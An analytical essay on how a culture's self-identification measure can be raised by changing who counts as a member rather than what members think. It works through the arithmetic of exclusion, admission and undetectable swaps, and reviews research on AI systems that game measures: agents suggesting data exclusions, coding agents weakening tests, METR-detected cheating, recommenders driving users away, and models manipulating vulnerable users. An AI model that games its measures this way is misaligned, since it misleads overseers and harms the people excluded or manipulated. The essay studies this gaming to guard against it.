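# Changing who counts as a member to keep a culture's self-identification measure high

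## What a self-identification measure is and how it can be gamed

A self-identification measure is a number calculated from people's answers about whether they belong to a culture and recognise its present form as theirs. Governments gather such answers in censuses, and psychologists use questionnaires. The number could be used to test whether a culture has survived. On this test, a culture has continued if enough members still say it is theirs, however much it has changed. Anyone whose job is to preserve a culture, including an AI system instructed to do so, would then have an obvious reason to raise the number, and some ways of raising it do nothing for the culture.

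Most defenders of cultural preservation accept that languages borrow words, rituals get shorter, and farming peoples move to the city. But they then need some way to tell a culture that has changed from one that has ended and been replaced by something with the same name. A list of essential traits would do this, but it would fix the culture as it was when the list was written, and somebody would have to write it, often an official or a scholar from outside. There is also no neutral definition of culture to use instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the description of culture as a "notoriously ambiguous concept", and its examples range from Hasidic communities in New York to British football fans.

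Asking members whether they identify with the culture avoids both problems. They can identify with a form of it that their grandparents would hardly have recognized, and no outsider has to decide what the culture is. New Zealand's early censuses instead classified people by ancestry. They had a category for the "Māori-European half-caste", and the 1936 form asked people for fractions, such as three-quarters European and one-quarter Māori. New Zealand adopted self-defined ethnicity only in the 1970s. Some political philosophers prefer to test a culture's continuity by whether each generation controls the upbringing of the next, but that test also requires deciding who belongs to each generation.

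### Two instruments

New Zealand now asks residents in each census which ethnic group or groups they belong to. According to *Review of the Measurement of Ethnicity*, a discussion document from the national statistics office, Stats NZ, the question rests on the principle that ethnicity is self-perceived and that a person can belong to more than one group. Notes to the 2023 census data on Figure.NZ, a site that republishes official statistics, describe the answer as a measure of cultural affiliation rather than of race, ancestry, nationality or citizenship. According to the notes, people may report different ethnicities, and a different number of them, depending on the context in which they are asked.

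A census item records whether a person identifies with a group. An attachment scale records how strongly. The psychologist Jean Phinney published one of the most used in 1992, for adolescents and young adults, and her instruction sheet, *The Multigroup Ethnic Identity Measure (MEIM)*, gives the later twelve-item version in full. The respondent first completes the sentence "In terms of ethnic group, I consider myself to be", and then rates twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Seven of them concern commitment, for example:

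- "I have a strong sense of belonging to my own ethnic group."
- "I have a lot of pride in my ethnic group."
- "I am happy that I am a member of the group I belong to."

The other five concern exploration, such as having spent time learning about the group's history, or taking part in its food, music and customs. The score is the mean of the twelve ratings, though a researcher who only wants to measure the sense of belonging can use the seven commitment items alone. Further questions about the respondent's own and parents' ethnicity, with "Mixed" among the options, help identify the respondent's heritage but don't count toward the score. Phinney and Ong (2007) later revised the scale again, cutting it to six items.

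### The roll, the answers and the rule

Both instruments have the same three parts. There is a roll, the set of people whose answers the measure counts. There are the answers those people give. And there is a rule that combines the answers into one number. Write R for the roll, and let a(i) be 1 if person i answers yes and 0 otherwise. The simplest rule gives the affirmation share, the fraction of people on the roll who answer yes:

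affirmation share = (sum of a(i) over everyone in R) ÷ (number of people in R)

Discussions of measurement mostly concern the wording of the questions, but who counts as a member can also distort the result. In Phinney's scale, "my own ethnic group" means whatever the respondent wrote in the blank. Suppose a researcher wants the average attachment of Mexican Americans and takes everyone who wrote "Mexican American". A man who has stopped thinking of himself that way writes something else, so his indifference doesn't lower the average. The average could hold steady for decades while the group shrank to almost nothing. Phinney designed the scale to study how identity develops in individuals, so this isn't a flaw in it, but it matters a good deal to anyone who uses the scale to test whether a culture is surviving.

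A national census has nearly the reverse property. Its roll is the whole resident population, which nobody can easily edit, but the ethnicity question alone doesn't identify the people who might have answered "Māori" and didn't. New Zealand added a separate question on Māori ancestry in 1991, and the fraction of people with that ancestry who also identify as Māori would come close to an affirmation share. The roll would then depend on someone's decision to define it by descent.

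### An example community

An invented community has 1,000 people on its roll. Asked whether the culture in its present form is theirs, 700 say yes. Another 150 say no. These are dissenters, members who reject the dominant account of what the culture is or requires. The remaining 150 say "partly". These are hybrid members, who belong to more than one culture by descent, marriage or practice. Only a yes adds to the affirmation share, and the culture is judged to be surviving if that share is at least 80%. Here it is 70%, so the culture fails the test.

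The result depends on the rule for counting "partly" answers. If a "partly" counted as half a yes, the share would be 77.5%, and the culture would still fail. If it counted as a full yes, the share would be 85%, and the culture would pass comfortably. On a five-point scale with yes as 5, "partly" as 3 and no as 1, the same community would average 4.1, which sounds healthy. None of these rules is the correct one, but whoever sets the test can choose one in advance and write it down. The membership roll is harder to fix in advance, because people are always being born, dying, marrying in and drifting away.

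### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

Suppose the community asks an optimizer to reach 80%. An optimizer is an agent, human or artificial, that searches for whatever action most raises a given measure. The risk is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. According to Goodhart's law, an older idea from economics about the same problem, a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The affirmation share may track the health of the culture quite well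 while nobody is trying to raise it, but it may stop doing so once somebody has a reason to push it up.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such collapses. In the first, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In another, extreme values of the measure occur only in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. The remaining two involve interference with causes, either by the person who set the measure or by another agent with different goals. In one version of the last, which closely fits the example community, the agent finds and changes a cause of the measure that the person who set it had treated as constant or never observed. Membership is such a cause, since someone who writes "at least 80% of members must say yes" is probably assuming that the members are fixed and only their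 opinions might change.

Strong optimizers make this worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the specification, while a poorer one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. Similarly, a less skilled official who needs 80% of members to identify with the culture might put on more festivals because he doesn't think of changing who counts as a member.

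### Changing minds and changing the roll

With the rule fixed, the example community can get from 70% to 80% in two ways. The first is to change attitudes, so that 100 of the 300 people who do not say yes now start to say it. The second is a boundary change, which is any change in who is on the roll rather than in what the people on it think.

A self-identification measure can change because the same people give different answers. In New Zealand's 2001 census, 2.4% of people who specified an ethnicity gave a response such as "New Zealander" or "Kiwi". By 2006 the share had risen to 11.1%, and the number of people from about 85,000 to about 429,000. *In Search of Ethnic New Zealanders* attributes the vast majority of the increase to individuals changing their identification, since neither migration, births nor changes to the questionnaire could obviously account for it. The check on migration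 and births was necessary because an influx of people who already identified as New Zealanders could have produced the same two percentages.

Writers on AI have mostly worried about systems changing people's attitudes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender trained to do well over a long horizon has a direct incentive to shift its users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A preservation agent could do the same to dissenters, by persuasion or by harsher means. It could also make the reforms dissenters want, which would raise the share by the same amount, but few people would call that gaming.

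*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) treats both routes together. It considers a system scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its score by predicting better or by making its user base more predictable, either by changing what each kind of user likes or by changing which kinds of user are present. For instance, a news outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, which could raise a recommender's score.

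Krueger and colleagues built a small simulation in which a recommender could change both its users' interests and which users came back. Showing a user an article always raised that type of user's interest in the topic, and users came back more or less often according to how much the top article interested them. The researchers compared ordinary training with a version that ran 20 recommenders side by side and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best, using accuracy as the score in both. In the competitive version, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests and the make-up of the audience also drifted faster. After a few hundred steps the audience typically consisted of a single type of user, although nobody had specified that anyone should leave. Because the simulation was built to allow departures, it cannot show how often real systems drive people away, and the extra drift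 appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. It does show that changing the training method, without changing the measure, can be enough to make a system raise its score partly by changing who is counted.

Changing who counts as a member becomes a problem when someone picks the members for their effect on the number, but it is not suspect in itself. The philosopher Charles Taylor, writing about French-speaking Quebec in *The Politics of Recognition*, observes that policies aimed at survival "actively seek to create members of the community". Quebec's schooling law, roughly speaking, kept francophones and immigrants out of English-language schools so that there would be French-speakers in the next generation. Taylor defends this, provided that the society protects fundamental rights and respects those who do not share its goal. What a culture's defenders do now partly determines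 who its future members are, so a test that forbade every influence on membership would forbid most cultural policy.

An optimizer can do that in three ways. It can exclude people who would answer no or "partly", which raises the share of yes answers among those who remain. It can admit compliant converts, people let in because they are expected to give the wanted answer. Or it can arrange for an outside authority to accept the answer of a certified spokesperson, either one person or one body, as the whole group's answer. These methods involve very different numbers of people, but none requires any of the original 1,000 to change their mind.

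### A predicted failure

Researchers have seen AI systems change what gets counted in other kinds of measures. This is the evidence for predicting that an AI system would game a cultural measure like this one.

The closest behaviour comes from Meta, where an agent helps staff read the results of A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a number of sessions the agent recommended dropping the readings from unfavourable days. Like striking dissenters off a membership roll, this raises the average without changing what it is meant to measure. The staff wanted positive results, and some asked outright for reasons to justify removing a date, so the agent was going along with them at least as much as it was pursuing a score. Daley and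 colleagues add that searching for such exclusions once took an analyst hours and now takes seconds. Meta has begun to audit finished sessions for exclusions that someone proposed after seeing the data.

Coding agents do this more bluntly, by tampering with the tests that judge their work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways they do it, including weakening a test and marking it so that it does not run. Skipping a test is rather like never asking a member whether they identify with the culture. It is hard to say how often to expect such behaviour, since *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents refused to select favourable analyses in one setting but made such selections in up to 100% of their analyses in another.

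METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found a higher rate of detected cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It was trying to estimate the length, in human working time, of software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Leaving out the cheating attempts instead of counting them as failures therefore raised the estimate about sixfold, with no change in the model's behaviour. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement.

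Removing 150 people from a community is harder than deleting a day of data or skipping a test, either of which takes one line of code. It requires a membership register and someone with authority over it, so an AI system would need that authority or influence over the people who hold it.

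## How changing who is counted raises the measure

### How many people each method takes

The definition of the affirmation share determines how many people an optimizer must persuade, exclude or admit. Let N be the number of people on the roll, A the number who answer yes, and t the target share. The community passes the test if A is at least tN. In the example community, tN is 80% of 1,000, or 800, but only 700 people answer yes, so the community is 100 short.

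Persuading someone adds one yes and leaves the required number at 800. If x people change their minds, then:

(A + x) ÷ N = t, so x = tN − A = 100

Excluding someone who would not have said yes adds nothing to A. It does make the roll smaller, which lowers the required number of yeses by t, or 0.8 of a person. Closing the gap this way takes a few more people:

A ÷ (N − x) = t, so x = (tN − A) ÷ t = 125

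A newcomer who says yes adds one yes but also raises the requirement by 0.8, so each admission closes only a fifth of a person's worth of the gap:

(A + x) ÷ (N + x) = t, so x = (tN − A) ÷ (1 − t) = 500

For other targets the same community would need these numbers, rounded up to whole people:

| Target share | Persuade | Exclude | Admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50 | 67 | 200 |
| 80% | 100 | 125 | 500 |
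| 90% | 200 | 223 | 2,000 |
| 95% | 250 | 264 | 5,000 |

Reaching a target of 50% by exclusion involves as many people as reaching it by admission. Above 50%, exclusion involves fewer people than admission, and near 100% it involves hardly more than persuasion. Setting a strict target as a safeguard therefore makes exclusion look better compared with both admission and persuasion.

Each exclusion also raises the share by more than the one before. Removing the first 100 people who do not say yes lifts the share from 70% to 77.8%, removing the next 100 lifts it to 87.5%, and removing the last 100 lifts it to 100%. An agent that has started to exclude people therefore has more reason to continue with each person it removes. Admission has diminishing returns, with the first 100 converts adding 2.7 points and the next 100 adding 2.3.

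The total effort depends on the effort per person as well as the number of people. Exclusion takes less effort than persuasion whenever removing one person takes less than t times the effort of persuading one, which here means less than 80%. For admission, the effort per person has to be less than 20% of that needed for persuasion. Both conditions are easy to imagine. A man who has opposed the elders for thirty years may be impossible to persuade, while taking him off the register requires only a signature.

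All of this assumes that the optimizer knows how everyone will answer. If a fraction e of the people it excludes would have said yes, it must exclude (tN − A) ÷ (t − e) people, which is 143 if it is wrong about one in ten of them. If it picks people at random, e is 0.7 and the formula gives 1,000, the entire community, because random exclusion doesn't change the share. Admission is far more sensitive to mistakes. If only a fraction q of the newcomers say yes, the optimizer must admit (tN − A) ÷ (q − t) of them. That is 1,000 people when nine in ten say yes, and no number is enough when only eight in ten do.

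A community can also combine the methods. Excluding one dissenter and admitting one compliant convert raises the share exactly as much as changing one member's mind, because A rises by one and N stays the same. A hundred such swaps would bring the example community to 80% with 1,000 people still on the roll, so anyone who checked only the community's size would not notice the change.

### Splitting a change into its parts

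When a group average changes between two dates, the part that comes from people entering or leaving the group is a composition effect. To separate it from real changes of mind, sort everyone into stayers, who are on the roll at both dates, leavers and entrants. The change in the average is then the sum of three terms:

- attitude change = stayers' new average − stayers' old average
- exit effect = stayers' old average − old average of the whole roll
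- entry effect = new average of the whole roll − stayers' new average

When the terms are added, the stayers' averages cancel, leaving the new average minus the old one. The exit effect also equals the fraction of the old roll that left, multiplied by the stayers' old average minus the leavers' old average. It is therefore close to zero if the two averages were about the same.

If the example community excludes its 150 dissenters, 700 of the remaining 850 people say yes and the share rises from 70% to 82.4%. The dissenters made up 15% of the original membership and none of them said yes, so the exit effect is 0.15 × 82.4, or 12.4 points. This accounts for the entire rise, since nobody's opinion of the culture has changed.

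A composition effect can also hide a decline. Suppose an agent excludes the 150 dissenters, and the quarrel puts off 50 people who used to say yes. The agent then admits 150 compliant converts to make up the numbers. The roll is back to 1,000, of whom 800 say yes, so the community passes the test at exactly 80%. The rise of ten points breaks down as follows:

| Term | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
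| Attitude change | 650/850 − 700/850 | −5.9 |
| Exit effect | 700/850 − 700/1,000 | +12.4 |
| Entry effect | 800/1,000 − 650/850 | +3.5 |
| Whole change | 800/1,000 − 700/1,000 | +10.0 |

So the culture passes just after losing support among the people who stayed.

The split doesn't identify causes. Expulsion, emigration and death all produce an exit effect. The 50 disappointed members count as attitude change even though the expulsions caused the change, and if the expulsions had instead frightened 50 people into saying yes, that would count as positive attitude change. The calculation also requires knowing which individuals answered at both dates, so two anonymous surveys of the same community give only the total change.

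An optimizer can raise a yes-or-no measure by excluding anyone who doesn't say yes, and an average rating by excluding anyone below the average, which can include people who like the culture well enough. The example community averages 4.1 on the five-point scale, so even a member who answered 4 would pull the average down slightly, and the hybrid members, who answered 3, pull it down more. Once the 150 dissenters are excluded, the average rises to 4.65, and a member who answered 4 is now well below it. If the optimizer keeps excluding everyone below each new average, only the people who gave the top answer remain.

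### Shares, averages and totals

Excluding members cannot, however, raise the total number of yes answers, and excluding a supporter by mistake lowers it. In the example community, the total remains 700 after the agent has excluded every dissenter and every hybrid member. The sum of scores on the five-point scale falls from 4,100 to 3,950 when the agent excludes the dissenters, because each of them had contributed one point.

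This protection fails if some answers are subtracted from the measure. Suppose the community reports yeses minus noes. With 700 yeses and 150 noes, the figure is 550, and excluding the people who answered no raises it to 700.

Using a total as the measure also gives an agent a reason to admit more people. Each convert adds one yes, and there is no required share of yes answers for newcomers to dilute. On the five-point scale, an agent could raise the total even by admitting people who strongly disagree, because each of them adds one point. A total also depends on population size, so it falls when the birth rate falls, and a small, devoted culture would look worse every decade than a large, indifferent one.

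Companies that run recommendation systems can measure either the number of users or an average across them. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a platform that users join and leave, and judges it by the number of users it retains in the long run and the average quality of their recommendations. It treats the number of users as the core measure because technology companies constantly want to grow, but notes that a developer might instead track an average such as the click-through rate. A developer who reported only the average could raise it by losing the users the system served badly.

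Requiring both a high share and a large total would stop an agent that only excludes people and hinder one that only admits them, but it wouldn't stop an agent from swapping members. In the example where the agent excluded 150 people and admitted 150 others, the share rose from 70% to 80% and the total from 700 to 800.

### The Will Rogers phenomenon

Moving one person between two groups can raise the average of both. This is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian who joked in the 1930s that when the Okies left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence of both states. Both averages would rise only if the migrants were less intelligent than the average Oklahoman but more intelligent than the average Californian.

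The name comes from medicine. In *The Will Rogers phenomenon*, Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. The later patients had higher six-month survival in each of the three main stages of the disease. New diagnostic imaging had contributed to this apparent improvement in treatment by revealing silent, spreading tumours that doctors in the 1950s would have missed. Patients with these tumours moved from a "good" stage to a "bad" one. They were sicker than the others in the good stage and healthier than the others in the bad stage, so moving them raised survival in both without changing what happened to any individual.

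Reclassifying patients cannot change the average for all of them, yet overall survival was also higher in the later group. Feinstein and colleagues also found what they call a zero-time shift in favour of the later patients, which means roughly that their survival was counted from an earlier point in the illness. When they sorted both groups by symptoms instead, which new scanners could not alter, survival rates were similar.

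Moving a member from one culture to another can also raise the average of both. Culture P has four members, with attachment scores of 9, 8, 8 and 5, and culture Q has three, with scores of 4, 3 and 2. P averages 7.5 and Q averages 3. The person who scores 5 is a hybrid member, and the agent in charge of both membership rolls moves that person from P to Q. P now averages 8.33 and Q averages 3.5, but the average over all seven people stays at 5.57.

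The agent can then move one of the members who scored 8 out of P, which brings P's average to 8.5 and the other culture's to 4.4. Moving the other member who scored 8 brings the averages to 9 and 5. Both averages have risen at every step, and P now has one member.

A hybrid member may be more attached to one culture than to the other, so the agent would have to consider two scores for each person. Moving someone raises both averages if their attachment to the culture they leave is below its average and their attachment to the culture they join is above its average. This is true of people who are lukewarm about a strong culture and fairly keen on a weak one, and there may be many of them where two peoples have intermarried for generations.

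Moving members between cultures could change whether the example community passes. If each "partly" counts as half a yes, the community scores 77.5% and fails. A neighbouring culture of 500 people scores 40%. An agent looking after both moves the community's 150 hybrid members, who would say "partly" to either culture, into the neighbouring one. The community's score rises to 82.4%, which is a pass, and the neighbour's rises to 42.3%, but their combined score is still 65%. An agent with more cultures to look after could keep moving people from the culture with the highest average to the next highest, and so on, and report progress in all of them.

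No expulsion is necessary for this. Each hybrid member keeps a culture, and the agent could present the transfers as tidying up the records.

### Ethnic attrition

People also leave a group's rolls without being removed. The economists Brian Duncan and Stephen Trejo study ethnic attrition, in which the descendants of immigrants stop identifying with their ancestors' group. Most American surveys don't ask where a person's grandparents were born, so researchers following an immigrant group beyond the second generation have to rely on self-identification, which counts only the people who still claim membership.

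To find out who was missing from the count, Duncan and Trejo used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of 50,000 to 60,000 households. It asks adults where their parents were born, so for a child living with both parents, the researchers could tell where the grandparents were born and compare this with the answer to the survey's question on Hispanic origin. *The Complexity of Immigrant Generations* (Duncan and Trejo, 2016) summarises their findings for Mexican Americans. About 30% of third-generation children, those with American-born parents and at least one grandparent born in Mexico, were not identified as Mexican. Among third-generation youths aged 16 and 17, the high school dropout rate was 25% higher when the sample included only those identified as Mexican.

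The 25% figure compares the identified youths with the full group, which includes them, so the gap between youths who were identified and those who were not must be wider. If 30% of the 16- and 17-year-olds were also missing, their dropout rate was about a third of the identified youths' rate. Official statistics made progress look slower than it was because they left out many of the most successful descendants.

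With data from 2003 to 2013, Duncan and Trejo extended the comparison to ten countries of origin. The percentages below are in effect affirmation shares on a roll defined by descent:

| | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify as Hispanic | 99% | 93% | 82% |
| Identify as Asian | 96% | 79% | 58% |

The 82% figure for Hispanics is compatible with the earlier 70% for Mexican Americans because the later study accepted any Hispanic answer and used a questionnaire, revised in 2003, that produced more such answers. The Cato Institute, summarising an earlier paper by the same economists, reports a much longer decline in identification in the 1970 census, from 99% of immigrants from Spanish-speaking countries to 44% of the fourth generation and 6% of the fifth and later generations.

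Attrition makes Hispanic Americans look less educated than they are and Asian Americans look more educated. Second-generation Hispanics who did not identify as Hispanic had about three-quarters of a year more schooling than those who did, while second-generation Asians who did not identify as Asian had about three-fifths of a year less than those who did. An agent paid to raise the schooling of Asian Americans could have claimed credit for a gain that came from people no longer identifying as Asian.

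The distortion can hide progress between generations. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Mexican Americans, measurement and educational progress*, researchers who use birthplaces to assign people to generations find that schooling improves from Mexicans who immigrated as children to the third generation. When researchers instead use self-identification and group the third generation with all later ones, progress seems to stop after the second generation.

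Most of those who leave are hybrid members by descent. Among third-generation children, 98% of those with Hispanic ethnicity on both sides of the family were identified as Hispanic, compared with 65% of those with it on one side. For Asians the figures were 93% and 45%. This also helps explain the bias in schooling. *Ethnic Identification, Intermarriage, and Unmeasured Progress by Mexican Americans* (Duncan and Trejo, 2005) found that Mexican Americans who married non-Mexicans were substantially better educated than those who married within the group, and that their children were much less likely to be identified as Mexican.

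In *Immigrant Age at Arrival and the Intergenerational Transmission of Ethnic Identification*, Duncan and Trejo (2025) studied 281,076 American-born children of Mexicans who had immigrated before the age of 15. Among children whose parent arrived before the age of nine, 3.3% were not identified as Hispanic, compared with 2.2% of those whose parent arrived later. Differences in the parents' English, schooling, marriages and place of residence explained nearly all of this gap, and marriage to a non-Hispanic or American-born partner made up 86% of the explained part.

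In these studies, an adult in the household usually answered for the children, who may answer differently when they grow up. The third-generation samples in the 2016 study included only children living with two married parents. This probably understates attrition, because married couples are more often from the same group than unmarried couples.

People often stop identifying with a culture in ordinary ways, so an agent that wanted hybrid members off the roll might not have to exclude anyone. It could stop inviting mixed families to festivals, or let registrations lapse unless members remembered to renew them. The departures would resemble those that Duncan and Trejo found with no agent involved.

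### A simulated news recommender

In the simulated news recommender of 2020, competition between learners made the audience change faster. Krueger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing an incentive that is present from one that is revealed. An incentive to drive users away is present whenever some users are easier to predict than others. It stays hidden if the learning method never connects a recommendation with its later effect on the audience, but changing the method can reveal it.

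Krueger and colleagues first tested this with two simple problems. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the right prediction for both is always zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Learners with ordinary training, which corrects each prediction as it comes, didn't use this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, the same kind of competition they used for the recommenders. The learners then often made a wrong prediction that made the next one easier, especially when the population was large and learners were replaced frequently.

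In their second problem, a game, defecting gives an agent more reward on the current turn, but cooperating gives it more on the next. Population-based training again led agents to give up present reward for future reward, although their designers had set them to maximize only present reward. Even without this training, Q-learning, a standard method, also failed in 10 of 30 runs, under starting conditions that the researchers chose to make failure possible.

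The news recommender has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty score, which determines how often users of that type visit, and a level of interest in each topic. At each step the program draws a user, the recommender picks an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Two updates follow:

- new loyalty = old loyalty + 0.03 × the user type's interest in the topic shown
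- new interest in that topic = old interest + 0.003, after which the program rescales all of that type's interests

The chance that the next visitor belongs to a given type is proportional to e raised to the power of that type's loyalty, so modest differences in loyalty produce lopsided audiences. A type whose loyalty is 5 points higher than that of each of the nine others would make up 94% of visits. Interests cannot exceed 1 after rescaling, so each visit adds at most 0.03 to loyalty, and a lead of 5 takes at least 167 visits. The simulation never removes a type, but types that the recommender serves poorly count less and less toward its score.

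Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, starting each pair from the same random numbers. In population-based training, copies of the most accurate fifth of the models replaced the least accurate fifth every ten steps. Users' interests ended up further from their starting point with this training than without it. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user either way, so the training mostly affected how quickly the other types disappeared.

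Competition was associated with less drift than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, the level at which the extra drift appeared. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong performers can exploit the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues call their environment, with its built-in shifts, an "extremely crude representation of reality". The pattern also depended on their settings, holding as long as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

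The researchers also tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it doesn't benefit from having simplified the one it leaves. A culture could do the equivalent by rotating officials among communities, so that no official is ever judged on a membership roll they have purged. In the two simple problems, swapping reduced the bad behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. In the news recommender, it had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the drift when combined with competition, and without competition it mainly hampered learning. The researchers thought it unsuitable there because the 20 copies began with the same audience and then grew apart, so each recommender kept moving to users who needed different treatment. Rotated officials could have the same problem, since communities differ from the start.

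### Protecting opinions but not the roll

Two years later, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) repeated the simulation with 100 sets of random numbers and a different remedy. It labels part of the environment "delicate", meaning that a system should have no incentive to control it. This part includes users' interests but not their loyalty, on the assumption that a platform may fairly earn loyalty through good service. When choosing which recommenders to copy, the training process scores each one as though users' interests had developed independently of its recommendations or, in the simplest version, had not changed since the start.

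This slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy and, as intended, barely changed the drift in loyalty. Context swapping seemed to work at first but ended with more drift in interests than no remedy, apparently because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate. Some drift occurred even when the articles were chosen at random, because users in this world always grow fonder of whatever they see.

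The decision about loyalty is reasonable for a news site, but in a preservation agent it would leave the membership boundary unprotected. Someone who worried only about manipulation could apply this method to members' opinions, confirm that it worked, and still have an agent with a strong incentive to change the membership roll. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* says that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

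An audience can become lopsided even with no competition and no learning. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a platform with 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. Users in the first group have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, and those in the second, who like the platform's content slightly more, have a 50% chance. Anyone who receives no recommendation leaves, and a newcomer immediately takes their place. The newcomer's chance of belonging to each group equals that group's current share of users, because people tend to join places where they find others like themselves.

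If every user gets one chance per round, the first group's share p falls by about 0.1 × p × (1 − p) each round. The drop is 2.5 percentage points in the first round, and the losses continue until the group is a small fraction of the audience. The number of users stays at 1,000 throughout. The average chance of receiving a recommendation rises from 45% towards 50%, although the platform never changes how it treats each kind of user. A culture's affirmation share could rise in the same way if its less committed members leave and its new members come mostly through friends of those who remain.

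### Telling people apart

In the example community, the optimizer needs to exclude only 125 people if it can identify those who would not say yes. Experiments with language models suggest that a system can learn to distinguish people by their likely responses, though so far the models have used this ability to influence people, not to exclude them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small language model to get good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a personal problem to the model, which acted as a therapist. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone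 else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found little wrong with the model.

Telling the users apart was not very hard. The background text implied that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. A community's dissenters are usually even easier to identify, since they tend to say what they think at meetings.

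*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) reports that models used manipulative tactics more often when they had information about a person's weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average guilt-tripping score rose from 0.70 to 1.28 when it had this information.

Newer models do this without any special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They recorded which of two options each model recommended when given no goal, then told it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Given no goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to accept it.

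To check that the models were responding to weakness and not just selling harder, Jiang and colleagues paired each such message with one that stated the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the assigned option, and 12 exploited distress or financial strain to do so. Across the nine open-source models, a direct instruction raised the rate of pushing from 13.9% to 54.1%. The rate of exploitation then rose by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who mentioned financial strain than for those with no money worries, and mentioning distress raised it by 6.7 points. The models exploited customers who said they didn't understand the subject slightly less than those who said they did.

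An agent whose goal is to get members to say yes would be in much the same position as these assistants, except that it might also be able to decide whose answers count. Not every model pushes the option it is assigned, however. GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% of its replies, even when the instructions described the goal as approved company policy or offered it 100 points for success.

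## Rules for deciding who belongs, and how far they resist manipulation

A community that doesn't trust an agent with its membership roll could let the members decide who belongs, but it would first have to know who the members are. If the 150 dissenters in the example community can vote on the roll, they will presumably vote to stay on it. Denying them a vote would mean somebody had already excluded them. Political theorists face a similar circularity, called the boundary problem, when they ask which people should make up a democracy. No voting rule can solve it, because every voting rule needs an initial list of voters.

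Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's opinions into one decision. It takes the list of voters as given and works out which rules are possible.

### Kasher and Rubinstein's model

Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, consider a society of n people and a group within it whose members they call J's. Each person lists everyone they regard as a J, including themselves if they think they are one. A rule then combines the n lists into one. Kasher and Rubinstein mention two practical cases where someone must decide who belongs. Making Sikhs the legal guardians of certain temples requires deciding who is a Sikh, and Israel's Law of Return, under which Jews can become citizens, requires deciding who is a Jew.

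Everyone in the society has a say, including people who turn out not to be J's, so the model needs a list of the society's members but not a list of J's to start with. If the society is a whole country and the J's are a small minority, most of the opinions will come from people who have never met a J.

Kasher and Rubinstein propose five axioms for a reasonable rule:

- **Consensus.** If everyone agrees that a person is a J, that person is one. If everyone agrees that a person is not, that person isn't.
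- **Symmetry.** Two people in matching positions get the same result. Their positions match if they hold the same views about everyone else, everyone else holds the same views about them, and their views of themselves and each other correspond.
- **Monotonicity.** A J doesn't stop being one because somebody who used to reject them now accepts them, and a non-J doesn't become one because somebody withdraws their acceptance.
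- **Independence.** Whether a person is a J depends only on people's opinions about that person and on which of the others are J's.
- **The liberal principle.** If at least one person claims to be a J, the group can't be empty. If at least one person denies being a J, the group can't include everyone.

Only the liberal rule, under which a person is a J if and only if they say they are, satisfies all five. This is surprising because the liberal principle looks weak. It applies only when a rule would make nobody or everybody a J, and doesn't otherwise guarantee that anyone's claim will succeed.

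The proof starts with a rule that leaves out a woman who claims to be a J. By monotonicity, she would still be out if everyone else rejected her. M is the set of people who are J's in that case. The proof then changes the opinions about everyone else so that she and the members of M each accept only themselves, and all others accept nobody. By consensus, the people nobody accepts are not J's. She and the members of M are in matching positions, so by symmetry either all of them are J's or none are. By the liberal principle, they can't all be left out, so all of them are J's, including her. But nobody's opinion of her has changed, and the other J's are still the members of M, so by independence she should still be out, which is a contradiction. A similar argument covers someone who denies being a J.

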